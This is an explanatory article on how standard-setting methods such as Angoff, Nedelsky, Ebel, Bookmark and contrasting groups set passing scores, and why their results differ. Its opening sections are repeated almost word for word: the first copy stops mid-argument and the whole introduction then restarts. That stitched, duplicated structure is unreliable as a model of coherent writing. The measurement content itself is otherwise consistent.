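# When Different Standard-Setting Methods Give Different Passing Scores

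## What a cut score is and how the main methods set one

A cut score is the minimum test score a candidate needs to pass or to enter a category. On a pass/fail test, people usually call it the passing score. Licensing boards use cut scores to decide who may practise a profession, and school systems use them to sort pupils into levels such as basic, proficient and advanced. Experts in the field judge how good is good enough, and a set procedure, called a standard-setting method, turns their judgments into a score. Many methods exist (Cizek, in *Setting Passing Scores*, cites a count of 38 as early as 1986), and two methods applied to the same test often give different cut scores.

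*Using the results of multiple standard setting methods to inform policy* (Davis-Becker and Buckendahl, 2011) describes a school district where different exercises gave different cut scores on the same mathematics test. The case is adapted from a real one to protect the district's identity. In one exercise, teachers judged whether a pupil who was barely at Level 2, the second lowest of four levels, would get each question right. Their answers put the boundary between Levels 1 and 2 at 34 percent of the total score. In another, the same teachers marked on their class rosters the level each pupil had shown during the school year. Comparing those marks with the pupils' test scores put the boundary at 48 percent. The lower boundary places 2 percent of the district's pupils in Level 1, and the higher one places 12 percent there. At the Level 4 boundary, the question exercise gave the higher cut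 score, 95 percent compared with 77 percent from the rosters.

Davis-Becker and Buckendahl had concerns about both exercises, but they rated the teachers as qualified and properly trained for each. So the district had two credible results that were 14 percentage points apart.

### The words and the number

The teachers worked from a description of what a Level 2 pupil can do. This description is a performance standard, which states in words how good is good enough. The cut score is meant to express that standard as a number. Kane (2002), writing for American bar examiners, calls the performance standard the conceptual definition of readiness for practice and the passing score the operational one. A performance standard for a bar examination would describe the situations a new lawyer is likely to meet and how well the lawyer should handle them. People can agree completely on a performance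 standard and still set different cut scores, as the district did.

The panel is the group of experts who make the judgments in one run of a method. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, suggest 10 to 15 judges, meeting for at least two full days. Training tends to take up most of the first day. The panel recommends a cut score, which a school board or licensing body then adopts, changes or rejects. That body may have its own reasons for its decision, such as preferring to pass a doubtful candidate rather than fail one.

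Nearly everything the panel does depends on its idea of the borderline candidate, a real or imagined person who only just meets the performance standard. On a pass/fail test, Zieky and Perie place this person at the boundary between the best candidate who deserves to fail and the worst who deserves to pass. Judges tend to start picturing an ordinary competent candidate instead, and trainers have to correct them, because a cut score set at the level of the typical competent candidate would fail about half of the competent ones.

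Zieky and Perie say plainly that there is no "true" cut score that a perfect panel with a perfect method would find. Early researchers often wrote as though there were one, and as though the panel's job was to estimate it the way a pollster estimates a vote share. Cizek describes how the field gave up that idea. Without a true score, nobody can settle a gap like the district's by asking which of the two numbers is closer to it.

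The main methods are either test-centered or examinee-centered. In a test-centered method, judges look at the test questions and estimate how a borderline candidate would do on them. In an examinee-centered method, judges look at real people or their work, and the cut score comes from those people's test scores.

### Judging the questions: Angoff, Nedelsky, Ebel and Bookmark

William Angoff described the best-known method in 1971, in two versions. In the first, a judge decides for each question whether a "minimally acceptable person" would answer it correctly, and the number of yeses is that judge's cut score. The district's teachers used a version of this. The second version, which Angoff put in a footnote, is what most people now mean by the Angoff method. For each question, the judge estimates the probability that a borderline candidate would answer correctly. A judge who is uncomfortable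 with probabilities can picture 100 borderline candidates and say how many would get it right. On a multiple-choice question, the estimate should not normally fall below the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.25 with four options.

Ricker (2006), in *Setting Cut-Scores*, sets out the arithmetic. Add up each judge's probabilities over all the questions, then average the totals over the judges:

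Angoff cut score = (1/J) × Σⱼ Σᵢ pᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is judge j's probability for question i, and J is the number of judges. The inner sum is the score judge j expects a borderline candidate to get.

In an invented example, a panel of three judges rates a test of 50 one-point questions. The first judge's probabilities add up to 29, the second's to 31 and the third's to 33. The cut score is the average of these sums, 31, so the panel gives the borderline candidate, on average, a 62 percent chance of answering a question correctly.

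Real panels seldom stop after one round. In most "modified Angoff" procedures, the judges see one another's estimates, often along with data on how hard candidates found the questions, and then estimate again. Cizek reports ratings from 13 judges who went over ten questions twice. The panel's average rose only from 72.6 to 73.8 percent, but the standard deviation of the judges' individual averages fell from 6.90 to 4.65 points. The smaller spread may reflect real agreement, but Cizek points out that one domineering participant could also have produced it.

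Leo Nedelsky's method is older, from 1954, and works only with multiple-choice questions. For each question the judge crosses out the wrong answers that a borderline candidate would recognise as wrong. Nedelsky assumed that the candidate then guesses at random among the rest, which gives

expected score on a question = 1 / (number of answers left)

As in Angoff's method, the next steps are to sum the values over the questions and combine the judges' totals. Zieky and Perie illustrate the calculation with a grammar question that compares one contralto's singing with that of any other. A judge might decide that a borderline candidate would reject "more well than" and "more better over" but could fall for "the best of". That leaves "the best of" and the correct answer, so the question contributes 0.5. With five options, the only possible values are 0.20, 0.25, 0.33, 0.50 and 1, so a judge who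 thinks the borderline candidate has an 80 percent chance of answering correctly cannot record that estimate.

Robert Ebel's method, from 1972, has two stages. Each judge first sorts the questions by difficulty (easy, medium or hard) and by relevance (essential, important, acceptable or questionable), which makes a grid of 12 cells. The judge then considers each cell as a whole: out of a large number of questions like these, what share would a borderline candidate answer correctly? The cut score follows from a weighted sum:

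Ebel cut score = sum over the 12 cells of (questions in the cell × expected share correct)

In Cizek's example, five judges each classify the 100 questions on a test, making 500 placements. The judges put 94 of them in the "essential, easy" cell, where they expected a borderline candidate to get everything right, and 153 in "important, medium", where they expected 70 percent. The weighted average over the whole grid is 75.26 percent, so a candidate needs 76 questions correct. One drawback of the method is that judges may find some questions to be of questionable relevance, which casts doubt on whether those questions belong on the test. Judges may also struggle to separate difficulty from relevance, since the two often go together.

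The Bookmark method dates from 1996 and is now widely used in American school testing. The organisers print the questions from easiest to hardest, one to a page. The judge starts at the front and decides for each question whether a borderline candidate would be likely to answer it correctly. The judge places a bookmark at the first question that such a candidate would not be likely to get right. "Likely" usually means a probability of at least 0.67, and the choice of probability affects the cut score.

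Turning a bookmark into a score takes some statistics. The method relies on item response theory, a family of models that place the ability of candidates and the difficulty of questions on a single scale. In the simplest of these, the Rasch model, a candidate of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

Setting P to 0.67 and solving for ability gives

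θ = b + ln(0.67/0.33) = b + 0.708

So a bookmark on a question of difficulty b corresponds to a candidate whose ability is 0.708 units above b. The organisers take the mean or median of these abilities across the judges, then calculate the expected whole-test score of a candidate with that ability. Some programmes use models with more parameters, which follow the same logic with slightly different algebra.

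The cut score can be much higher than the page number a judge bookmarks. *Setting Performance Standards* (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004) gives an example from a 50-point British reading test for 11-year-olds. Twelve judges placed bookmarks for the lowest boundary, and none went past page 6 of the booklet, yet the cut score was about 15 points. A pupil with a two-thirds chance on the question on page 6 has better odds on some of the earlier pages and some chance, often a decent one, on each of the 44 pages that follow, so the pupil's expected total is well above 6 points.

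### Judging the people: borderline group and contrasting groups

The borderline group method is the simplest of the six. Judges who know the candidates, such as teachers or supervisors, name the ones whose skills are right on the border. The organisers look up those candidates' test scores and take the median:

borderline group cut score = median test score of the candidates judged borderline

They use the median because a candidate in this group with a very high or very low score probably does not belong there, and a few such scores hardly affect the median. The method is working if the group's scores lie close together, but not if they spread over most of the scale. In that case, the judges may have named people they found hard to assess, disagreed about the standard, or responded to qualities the test does not measure. Even when the method works, the group may be too small, since borderline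 candidates are usually a small share of those who take a test.

In the contrasting-groups method, judges sort candidates into qualified and unqualified groups without knowing their test scores, so they do not have to identify borderline candidates. The organisers then calculate the percentage of candidates at each score level whom the judges called qualified. This percentage is low at the bottom of the scale and high at the top, but it usually rises unevenly and needs smoothing. The usual cut score is the point where the smoothed percentage reaches 50. Below that point, a candidate is more likely to be unqualified than qualified.

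The 50 percent rule treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad. Zieky and Perie show how to adjust it when they are not. If passing an unqualified candidate does c times as much harm as failing a qualified one, the cut score belongs where

share qualified = c / (1 + c)

That is 67 percent when a wrong pass is twice as bad as a wrong fail, and 75 percent when it is three times as bad. For an airline pilot's licence, c should be large. For a test that decides who gets an expensive remedial course, a wrong fail may be the worse mistake, in which case the cut score should be lower.

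Return to the invented 50-question test. Suppose that judges have sorted the candidates into two groups of equal size. The competent ones average 40 points and the others average 28. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6. Since the curves have the same width and the same height, they cross exactly halfway between the two averages:

contrasting groups cut score = (40 + 28) / 2 = 34

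A candidate who scores 34 points is as likely to be competent as not. With these figures, the odds of being competent at a score of x are e^((x − 34)/3), so a board that thought a wrong pass twice as harmful as a wrong fail would raise the cut score to about 36. The crossing point would also shift if one group were larger than the other. The district's roster exercise used only the halfway step, putting each boundary midway between the average scores of neighbouring groups.

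The Angoff panel said 31 and the contrasting groups say 34. Three points out of 50 may not sound like much, so it is worth working out who is affected:

| Cut score | Competent candidates who fail | Other candidates who pass | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 (Angoff) | 7% | 31% | 38% |
| 34 (contrasting groups) | 16% | 16% | 50% |

The failure rate is the share of test takers who would fail. Twelve percent of test takers would pass under one method and fail under the other. Their scores are in a crowded part of the score distribution, so a small change in the cut score changes the result for many of them.

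Kane describes a newer, related method for examinations with essays. Judges read several answers by each candidate and rate them as a set on a scale from 2 to 8, where 5 means the work just meets the performance standard. A regression line then links the ratings to the candidates' test scores, and the cut score is the test score that corresponds to a rating of 5. Kane thinks 50 to 100 candidates, with three or four essays each, would probably be enough. One advantage is that every candidate's work helps determine the line, so the organisers don't need to find many candidates exactly on the border.

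### Which kind of judgment to trust

Kane prefers examinee-centered methods for licensing because they ask judges to make a kind of decision they have practice in. An experienced lawyer has often judged whether a junior colleague's work was acceptable, but has probably never estimated how many borderline candidates out of 100 would get a particular multiple-choice question right. Zieky and Perie lean the same way. They recommend contrasting groups wherever the judges can be relied on to assess the same skills as the test, and they advise anyone who uses a test-centered method to check the result against the scores of real candidates. A 1993 report for the National Academy of Education went much further, calling the Angoff procedure "fundamentally flawed", partly out of doubt that judges can form a picture of a borderline candidate and keep it in mind through a whole test. Cizek noted a few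 years later that researchers had done little to test that charge.

Judging people has its own weaknesses. A teacher asked about a pupil's writing may be influenced by the pupil's punctuality. Richard Jaeger, a measurement specialist whom Cizek quotes, also expected judges to put candidates they barely knew in the borderline group to avoid deciding. An examinee-centered method needs candidates who have already taken the test and judges who know them or can see their work. A panel that judges questions can work before anyone has taken the test, and it can include employers or community leaders who have never met a candidate.

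I would not treat the two families as sealed off from each other, though.

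## What a cut score is and how the main methods set one

A cut score is the lowest test score at which a candidate passes or enters a category. On a pass/fail test, people usually call it the passing score. Licensing boards use cut scores to decide who may practise a profession, and school systems use them to sort pupils into levels such as basic, proficient and advanced. To set one, people who know the field judge how good is good enough, and a set procedure, called a standard-setting method, turns their judgments into a score. There are many such methods (Cizek's *Setting Passing Scores* cites a 1986 count of 38), and two of them will often give different cut scores for the same test.

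*Using the results of multiple standard setting methods to inform policy* (Davis-Becker and Buckendahl, 2011) describes a school district's mathematics test for which two methods gave different cut scores. The case is adapted from a real one to protect the district's identity. Teachers had to set the boundary between Level 1 and Level 2, the lowest two of four levels. In one exercise, they judged whether a pupil who was barely at Level 2 would get each question right, and their answers put the boundary at 34 percent of the total score. In another, the same teachers marked on their class rosters the level each pupil had shown during the school year. Comparing those levels with the pupils' test scores put the boundary at 48 percent. The lower boundary places 2 percent of the district's pupils in Level 1, while the higher one places 12 percent there. At the boundary of Level 4, the question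 exercise gave the higher cut score, 95 percent of the total score compared with 77 percent from the rosters.

Davis-Becker and Buckendahl had concerns about both exercises, but they rated the teachers as qualified and properly trained for each. So the district had two credible results that differed by 14 percentage points.

### The words and the number

The teachers worked from a description of what a Level 2 pupil can do. Such a description is a performance standard, which states in words how good is good enough. The cut score is an attempt to express that standard as a number, and people who agree completely on the standard can still arrive at different numbers. Kane (2002), writing for American bar examiners, calls the performance standard the conceptual definition of readiness for practice and the passing score the operational one. For a bar examination, the performance standard would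 describe the situations a new lawyer is likely to meet and how well the lawyer should handle them.

The panel is the group of experts who make the judgments in one run of a method. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, suggest 10 to 15 judges, meeting for at least two full days. The panel recommends a cut score, which a school board or licensing body then adopts, changes or rejects. That body may have its own reasons, such as preferring to pass a doubtful candidate rather than fail one.

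Nearly everything the panel does depends on the borderline candidate, the real or imagined person who only just meets the performance standard. On a pass/fail test, Zieky and Perie place this person at the boundary between the best candidate who still deserves to fail and the worst who still deserves to pass. Trainers have to steer the judges away from picturing a typical competent candidate instead, because a cut score set at that level would fail about half of the competent candidates.

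Zieky and Perie say plainly that there is no "true" cut score that a perfect panel with a perfect method would find. Early researchers often wrote as though there were one and the panel's job was to estimate it, the way a pollster estimates a vote share. Cizek describes how the field moved away from that idea. So nobody can settle a gap like the district's by asking which of its two scores is closer to the true one.

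The main methods fall into two families. In a test-centered method, judges review the test questions and estimate how a borderline candidate would do on them. In an examinee-centered method, judges evaluate real candidates or their work, and the cut score comes from those candidates' test scores.

### Judging the questions: Angoff, Nedelsky, Ebel and Bookmark

William Angoff described the best-known method in 1971, in two versions. In the first, a judge decides whether a "minimally acceptable person" would answer each question correctly, and the number of yeses is that judge's cut score. The district's teachers used a version of this. In the second, the judge estimates the probability that a borderline candidate would answer each question correctly. Angoff put this version in a footnote, but it is what most people now mean by the Angoff method. A judge who is uncomfortable with probabilities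 can picture 100 borderline candidates and say how many would answer the question correctly. On a multiple-choice question, the estimate should not normally fall below the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.25 with four options.

Ricker (2006), in *Setting Cut-Scores*, sets out the arithmetic. Add up each judge's probabilities over all the questions, then average the totals over the judges:

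Angoff cut score = (1/J) × Σⱼ Σᵢ pᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is judge j's probability for question i, and J is the number of judges. The inner sum is the score judge j expects a borderline candidate to get.

Suppose three judges rate a test of 50 one-point questions. The first judge's probabilities add up to 29, the second's to 31 and the third's to 33. The cut score is the average of these totals, 31, so the panel gives the borderline candidate, on average, a 62 percent chance of answering a question correctly.

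Real panels seldom stop after one round. In most "modified Angoff" procedures, the judges see one another's estimates, often along with data on how hard the questions were for actual candidates, and then estimate again. Cizek prints an example in which 13 judges rated ten questions twice. The panel's average barely moved, from 72.6 to 73.8 percent, but the standard deviation of the judges' individual averages fell from 6.90 to 4.65 points. Cizek points out that one domineering participant could have produced this narrowing, so it doesn't necessarily mean the judges were converging on a better estimate.

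Leo Nedelsky's method is older, from 1954, and works only with multiple-choice questions. For each question the judge crosses out the wrong answers that a borderline candidate would recognise as wrong. Nedelsky assumed that the candidate then guesses at random among the rest, which gives

expected score on a question = 1 / (number of answers left)

The remaining steps are the same as in Angoff's method, with values summed over the questions and then combined across judges. Zieky and Perie give the example of a grammar question about how well a contralto sings compared with any other. A judge might decide that a borderline candidate would reject "more well than" and "more better over" but could choose "the best of". That leaves "the best of" and the correct answer, so the question contributes 0.5. With five options, the only possible values are 0.20, 0.25, 0.33, 0.50 and 1, so a judge who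 thinks the borderline candidate has an 80 percent chance of answering correctly cannot record that estimate.

Robert Ebel's method, from 1972, has two stages. Each judge first sorts the questions by difficulty (easy, medium or hard) and by relevance (essential, important, acceptable or questionable), which makes a grid of 12 cells. The judge then considers each cell as a whole: out of a large number of questions like these, what share would a borderline candidate answer correctly? The cut score follows from a weighted sum:

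Ebel cut score = sum over the 12 cells of (questions in the cell × expected share correct)

Cizek gives an example in which five judges each classify the 100 questions on a test, making 500 placements in all. The judges put 94 of them in the "essential, easy" cell, where they expected a borderline candidate to get everything right, and 153 in "important, medium", where they expected 70 percent. The weighted average over the whole grid is 75.26 percent, so a candidate needs 76 questions correct to pass. One drawback of the method is that judges may rate some questions as having questionable relevance, which raises the question of why they are on the test. Judges may also struggle to judge difficulty and relevance separately, since the two often go together.

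The Bookmark method came later, in 1996, and is now widely used in American school testing. The organisers print the questions one to a page, from easiest to hardest. The judge starts at the front and places a bookmark at the first question that a borderline candidate would not be likely to answer correctly. "Likely" usually means a probability of at least 0.67, a convention that affects the cut score.

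Turning a bookmark into a score takes some statistics. The method relies on item response theory, a family of models that place the ability of candidates and the difficulty of questions on a single scale. In the simplest of these, the Rasch model, a candidate of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

Setting P to 0.67 and solving for ability gives

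θ = b + ln(0.67/0.33) = b + 0.708

So a bookmark on a question of difficulty b corresponds to a candidate whose ability is 0.708 units above b. The organisers take the mean or median of these abilities across the judges, then use the model to predict the whole-test score of a candidate with that ability. Some programmes use models with more parameters, which changes the algebra a little but not the logic.

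The cut score can differ considerably from the page number where judges place their bookmarks. In an example from *Setting Performance Standards* (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004), twelve judges placed bookmarks for the lowest boundary on a 50-point British reading test for 11-year-olds. None went past page 6 of the booklet, but the cut score was about 15 points. A pupil with a two-thirds chance of answering the question on page 6 correctly also has some chance on each of the 44 pages that follow, and those chances add to the pupil's expected score.

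### Judging the people: borderline group and contrasting groups

The borderline group method is the simplest of the six. Judges who know the candidates, such as teachers or supervisors, name the ones whose skills are right on the border. The organisers look up those candidates' test scores and take the median:

borderline group cut score = median test score of the borderline candidates

They use the median because a candidate in this group with a very high or very low score probably does not belong there, and a few such scores barely change the median. If the group's scores lie close together, the method is working. If they spread over most of the scale, something has gone wrong. The judges may have named people they found hard to assess, disagreed about the standard, or responded to qualities the test does not measure. Even when the method works, the group may be too small, since borderline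 candidates are usually a small share of test takers.

In the contrasting-groups method, judges sort candidates into qualified and unqualified groups without knowing their test scores, and do not have to identify borderline candidates. The organisers then calculate the percentage of candidates at each score level whom the judges called qualified. This percentage rises from low at the bottom of the scale to high at the top, but usually unevenly, so it needs smoothing. The usual cut score is the point where the smoothed figure reaches 50 percent. Below that point, a candidate is more likely to be unqualified than qualified.

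The 50 percent rule treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad. Zieky and Perie show how to adjust it when they are not. If passing an unqualified candidate does c times as much harm as failing a qualified one, the cut score belongs where

share qualified = c / (1 + c)

That is 67 percent when a wrong pass is twice as bad as a wrong fail, and 75 percent when it is three times as bad. For an airline pilot's licence, c should be large. For a test that decides who gets an expensive remedial course, a wrong fail may be the worse mistake, in which case the cut score should be lower.

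Return to the invented 50-question test. Suppose that judges have sorted the candidates into two groups of equal size. The competent ones average 40 points and the others average 28. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6. Since the curves have the same width and the same height, they cross exactly halfway between the two averages:

contrasting groups cut score = (40 + 28) / 2 = 34

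A candidate who scores 34 points is as likely to be competent as not. With these figures, the odds of being competent at a score of x are e^((x − 34)/3), so a board that thought a wrong pass was twice as harmful as a wrong fail would raise the cut score to about 36. The crossing point would also shift if one group were larger than the other. The district's roster exercise used only the halfway step, placing each boundary midway between the average scores of neighbouring groups.

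The Angoff panel arrived at 31 and the contrasting groups give 34. Three points out of 50 may not sound like much, so it is worth working out what happens to the candidates:

| Cut score | Competent candidates who fail | Other candidates who pass | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 (Angoff) | 7% | 31% | 38% |
| 34 (contrasting groups) | 16% | 16% | 50% |

The failure rate is the share of all test takers who would fail. Twelve percent of candidates would pass under one method and fail under the other. Their scores are in a crowded part of the score distribution, so a small change in the cut score changes the result for many of them.

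Kane describes a newer, related method for examinations with essays. Judges read several answers by each candidate and rate them together on a scale from 2 to 8, where 5 means the work just meets the performance standard. A regression line then links the ratings to the candidates' test scores, and the cut score is the test score that corresponds to a rating of 5. Kane thinks 50 to 100 candidates, with three or four essays each, would probably be enough. Every candidate's work helps determine the line, so the organisers do not need to find many candidates right at the border.

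### Which kind of judgment to trust

Kane prefers examinee-centered methods for licensing because they ask judges to do something they have practice in. An experienced lawyer has often decided whether a junior colleague's work was acceptable, but has probably never estimated how many borderline candidates out of 100 would get a particular multiple-choice question right. Zieky and Perie also recommend an examinee-centered method, contrasting groups, wherever the organisers can count on the judges to assess the same skills as the test. They advise anyone who uses a test-centered method to check the result against the scores of real candidates. A 1993 report for the National Academy of Education went much further and called the Angoff procedure "fundamentally flawed", partly because its authors doubted that judges can form a picture of a borderline candidate and keep it in mind through a whole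 test. A few years later, Cizek noted that researchers had done little to test that charge.

Judging people has its own weaknesses. A teacher rating a pupil's writing may be thinking of the pupil's punctuality. Richard Jaeger, a measurement specialist cited by Cizek, also expected judges to put candidates they barely knew in the borderline group. An examinee-centered method also needs candidates who have already taken the test and judges who know them or can see their work. A panel can judge questions before anyone has taken the test, and it can include employers or community leaders who have never met a candidate.

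The families are also less separate than their labels suggest, since Cizek observes that each relies on both kinds of judgment. A teacher sorting pupils still needs some idea of where the border lies, and an Angoff judge with twenty years in the classroom is surely thinking of real pupils. Compromise methods such as Hofstee's and Beuk's also use the failure rate that the judges would find acceptable.

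### Kane's three kinds of evidence

A cut score has no true value to be compared to, so it must be defended with other evidence. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl use Kane's scheme, which divides this evidence into three kinds. Procedural evidence covers whether the judges had the right qualifications and training, and whether the organisers chose a suitable method and followed it. Internal evidence covers how consistent the judgments are, such as how closely the judges agree on the cut score. External evidence comes from outside the standard-setting procedure, such as the candidates' results on another test of the same skills.

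The three Angoff judges in the invented example set cut scores within four points of one another. This agreement is internal evidence, and they could agree just as closely if they all shared the same mistaken idea of how hard the questions are. The contrasting-groups cut score of 34 does not use their fifty probabilities, so a mistake peculiar to estimating how people will do on questions cannot affect it. This is why the result of a second method counts as external evidence.

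Davis-Becker and Buckendahl say external evidence is generally the hardest kind to collect. It requires a second panel, a second method, or another test that the same candidates have taken and whose cut scores reflect the same expectations. The district had no such test, so it used more than one method, but with the same teachers. Any leniency they shared about what Level 2 means could therefore have affected both their Angoff and their roster judgments.

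The three kinds of evidence can conflict. Pitoniak (2002), in *Investigation of two standard setting methods for a licensure examination*, had two panels each use two newer methods, Direct Consensus and Item Cluster, in which judges work with groups of questions. The methods gave quite different cut scores. Only Item Cluster gave consistent results across the panels, which favours it on internal grounds. But the judges generally felt more positive about Direct Consensus, and its higher cut scores implied passing rates closer to the examination's usual ones.

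## How far apart the methods' passing scores have been

At the school district's Level 2 boundary, the higher cut score was about 1.4 times the lower one, which is close to the usual ratio in the research literature. In 1989 Richard Jaeger reviewed 12 studies in which researchers had applied more than one standard-setting method to the same test. The studies covered 32 tests, and for each one Jaeger divided the highest cut score by the lowest. The median ratio was about 1.5, according to Bontempo, Marks and Karabatsos (1998), who dispute Jaeger's interpretation of it in *A Meta-Analytic Assessment Of Empirical Differences In Standard Setting Procedures*.

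Jaeger also compared the highest and lowest failure rates that different methods produced on the same test. Linn (2003) reports in *Performance Standards* that the ratios ranged from 1.00 to 29.75, with a median of 2.74. On a typical test, the strictest method would have failed nearly three times as many people as the most lenient one. Jaeger called the choice of method "critical" and suggested that it might be prudent to use several methods and consider all the results before setting a cut score.

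Later accounts of the cut-score ratios don't quite match. Kaftandjieva (2004), in *Standard Setting*, gives a range of 1 to 42 and an average of 5.30. Kaftandjieva (2010), in *Methods for Setting Cut Scores in Criterion-referenced Achievement Tests*, gives a range of 1 to 52 and puts 15 of the 32 ratios near 1.5. The disagreement about the maximum matters less than it seems, because either figure implies an absurdly low cut score. On a 60-question test with four options per question, a ratio of 42 would need a lower cut score of one correct answer, but a candidate who guessed every answer would average 15. A few very large ratios can raise the average to 5.30 while the median stays near 1.5, so the median is the better guide to the typical ratio.

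Kaftandjieva's 2010 book illustrates how large a ratio of 1.5 is. On a good 50-question test of average difficulty, the standard error of measurement is usually about three points, which is roughly how much a candidate's score would typically change on an equivalent test. Cut scores of 26 and 39 have a ratio of 1.5 and are 13 points apart, more than four times the standard error. Few candidates could make up that difference through luck on the day. But this comparison can't establish that the methods caused the gap, because measurement error doesn't show how far apart two panels' cut scores would have been if both had used the same method.

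### Four methods on one reading test

*An Empirical Investigation of the Angoff, Ebel and Nedelsky Standard Setting Methods* (Poggio, Glasnapp and Eros, 1981), one of the studies in Jaeger's review, used ten Kansas competency tests in reading and mathematics, for grades 2, 4, 6, 8 and 11. Separate groups of teachers used the Angoff, Ebel, Nedelsky and contrasting-groups methods. The groups using the first three methods, which are test-centered, had about 25 teachers each, a large panel for this line of research.

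Linn reports four cut scores for the 60-question grade 8 reading test, which were 28, 39, 43 and 48. The lowest required pupils to get 47 percent of the questions right, and the highest required 80 percent. Just over 2 percent of pupils would have failed at the lowest cut score, compared with about 29 percent at the highest. Linn does not say which method gave which score, but adds that the methods differed substantially in every grade.

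The luck of which teachers ended up in which group is a poor explanation for the 20-point gap. Even if individual teachers' cut scores on this test had a standard deviation of 8 points, which would be a lot of disagreement, the average of 25 teachers would have a standard error of 8/√25 = 1.6 points. The difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, and the gap is almost nine times that. The two middle scores, however, are only 4 points apart, and two groups using the same method could plausibly differ by that much.

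The same three researchers returned to tests in these grades in 1983. *A Study of Judgmental Standard Setting Methods* (Washington, 1992) describes how they compared the Angoff cut scores with the average test scores of pupils whom teachers had classed as minimally competent. This is very nearly a comparison of Angoff with the borderline group method, except that it uses the mean instead of the median. The differences ranged from 3.6 questions in one direction, on the grade 8 reading test, to 5.5 questions in the other, on the grade 6 reading test. So even within the same subject, the procedure that was stricter in one grade was more lenient in the other.

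### Problems with the ratios

Jaeger's median of 1.5 sounds like a measure of how much methods differ, but several things besides method go into it.

The ratio of the higher score to the lower one is never below 1, and any difference raises it, including the ordinary difference between two panels that use the same method. If panels using one method on a hypothetical test set cut scores that vary around 30 with a standard deviation of 3, two such panels will differ by 3.4 points on average, a ratio of about 1.12. With four panels, the highest and lowest scores will be about 6.2 points apart on average, a ratio of about 1.23. A median of 1.5 is still well above these ratios, but 1 is clearly the wrong baseline for judging it.

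The four-panel figure is higher because the ratio depends on how many methods a study includes. The Kansas reading test has a ratio of 48/28 = 1.71, but its four cut scores make six pairs, with ratios of 1.10, 1.12, 1.23, 1.39, 1.54 and 1.71. Two of the four methods picked at random would have had an even chance of giving a ratio below about 1.3.

The ratio also doesn't show which method was stricter. Bontempo and colleagues point out that in Jaeger's 32 results, Angoff could be the strictest method on one test and the most lenient on the next, and both results would raise the median. The methods compared also changed from test to test, so one ratio might compare Nedelsky with Angoff and another Ebel with contrasting groups. The median therefore can't be used to predict how much a particular pair of methods will differ.

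The ratio also depends on how high the cut scores are. At the district's Level 2 boundary, the two exercises' cut scores were 14 percentage points apart and the ratio was 1.41. At the Level 4 boundary they were 18 points apart, but the ratio was only 1.23 because both scores were high.

This last problem is much worse for failure rates, which can be close to zero. A ratio of 2.74 can describe failure rates of 1 and 2.7 percent or of 30 and 82 percent. Jaeger's largest ratio, 29.75, could only have come from a test that fewer than 3.4 percent of people failed under the most lenient method, since the stricter method cannot fail more than 100 percent. On the Kansas test, the failure rates have a ratio of about 14, while the pass rates, 98 and 71 percent, have a ratio of 1.4. The difference of 27 percentage points is more informative than either ratio.

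A graph can avoid most of these problems. *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* plots the percentage of candidates failing under each of four methods against the average score for 26 examinations. Readers can follow each method separately, see which are stricter, and check whether the gaps between them change with how well the candidates did.

### The 1998 re-analysis

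Bontempo and colleagues tried to determine which method in each pair set the higher cut score. They found ten studies that reported cut scores from at least two methods, along with a measure of the scores' spread. These studies yielded 92 comparisons, all on multiple-choice tests. Many of the ten also appear in Jaeger's review, so the analysis largely re-examines the same evidence.

They used Angoff as the reference method, because it is the most common, and calculated an effect size known as Glass's Δ for each comparison:

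Δ = (cut score from the other method − Angoff cut score) / standard deviation of the Angoff cut score

The standard deviation measures how much the Angoff judges disagreed. In the invented 50-question example, the judges' totals of 29, 31 and 33 have a standard deviation of 2, so the contrasting-groups cut score of 34 gives Δ = (34 − 31)/2 = 1.5. A positive Δ means the other method was stricter than Angoff, and a negative Δ means it was more lenient.

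A large Δ can mean that the methods' passing scores were far apart or that the Angoff judges agreed closely. If the three judges had said 30, 31 and 32, the standard deviation would be 1 and the same three-point gap would give Δ = 3. Δ also cannot be converted into a failure rate.

The first analysis used a fixed-effects model, which assumes that every comparison of, say, Nedelsky with Angoff estimates the same true difference, and that the results vary only because panels are small. Comparisons with larger panels therefore get more weight. The second analysis used a random-effects model, which allows the true difference to vary between comparisons. The table gives the main results, including those for Jaeger's own method, in which judges decide for each question whether everyone who passes should be able to answer it.

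| Method compared with Angoff | Comparisons | Studies | Average Δ, fixed effects | 95% interval, random effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nedelsky | 29 | 8 | −1.33 | −3.61 to 1.15 |
| Contrasting groups | 22 | 3 | 0.01 | −1.50 to 1.44 |
| Ebel | 13 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.45 to 0.88 |
| Borderline group | 22 | 3 | 1.22 | −0.53 to 2.97 |
| Jaeger | 6 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.57 to 1.84 |

In the fixed-effects analysis, Nedelsky gave statistically significantly lower cut scores than Angoff, while the borderline group method and Jaeger's method gave significantly higher ones. Ebel's method gave slightly but significantly higher scores. The average over all 92 comparisons was −0.02 because the lenient and strict methods cancelled out, so it isn't evidence that the methods agree.

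The fixed-effects assumption did not hold, though. If small panels were the only reason for variation among comparisons of the same two methods, the Q statistic should have been about 87, but it was 347. Bontempo and colleagues therefore used the random-effects model, where only Jaeger's method differed significantly from Angoff's. They inferred that different procedures do not systematically produce different cut scores, and that a testing organisation can choose a method more for its ease of use than for its theoretical properties.

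I don't think the numbers support that inference. The random-effects intervals are remarkably wide for averages of 20 or 30 comparisons, apparently because they describe the spread of individual comparisons and not the uncertainty of the average. The paper estimates the variance between comparisons as

(Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw)

where k is the number of comparisons and w is the weight of each one. For Nedelsky, Q is 177.8, k is 29 and the weights add up to about 111. The variance is therefore at least 149.8/111 = 1.35, which makes the standard deviation at least 1.16. The interval in the table uses a standard deviation of 1.213, so it seems to be built from this between-comparison spread. The standard error of an average of 29 independent comparisons would be much smaller, about 1.213/√29 = 0.23.

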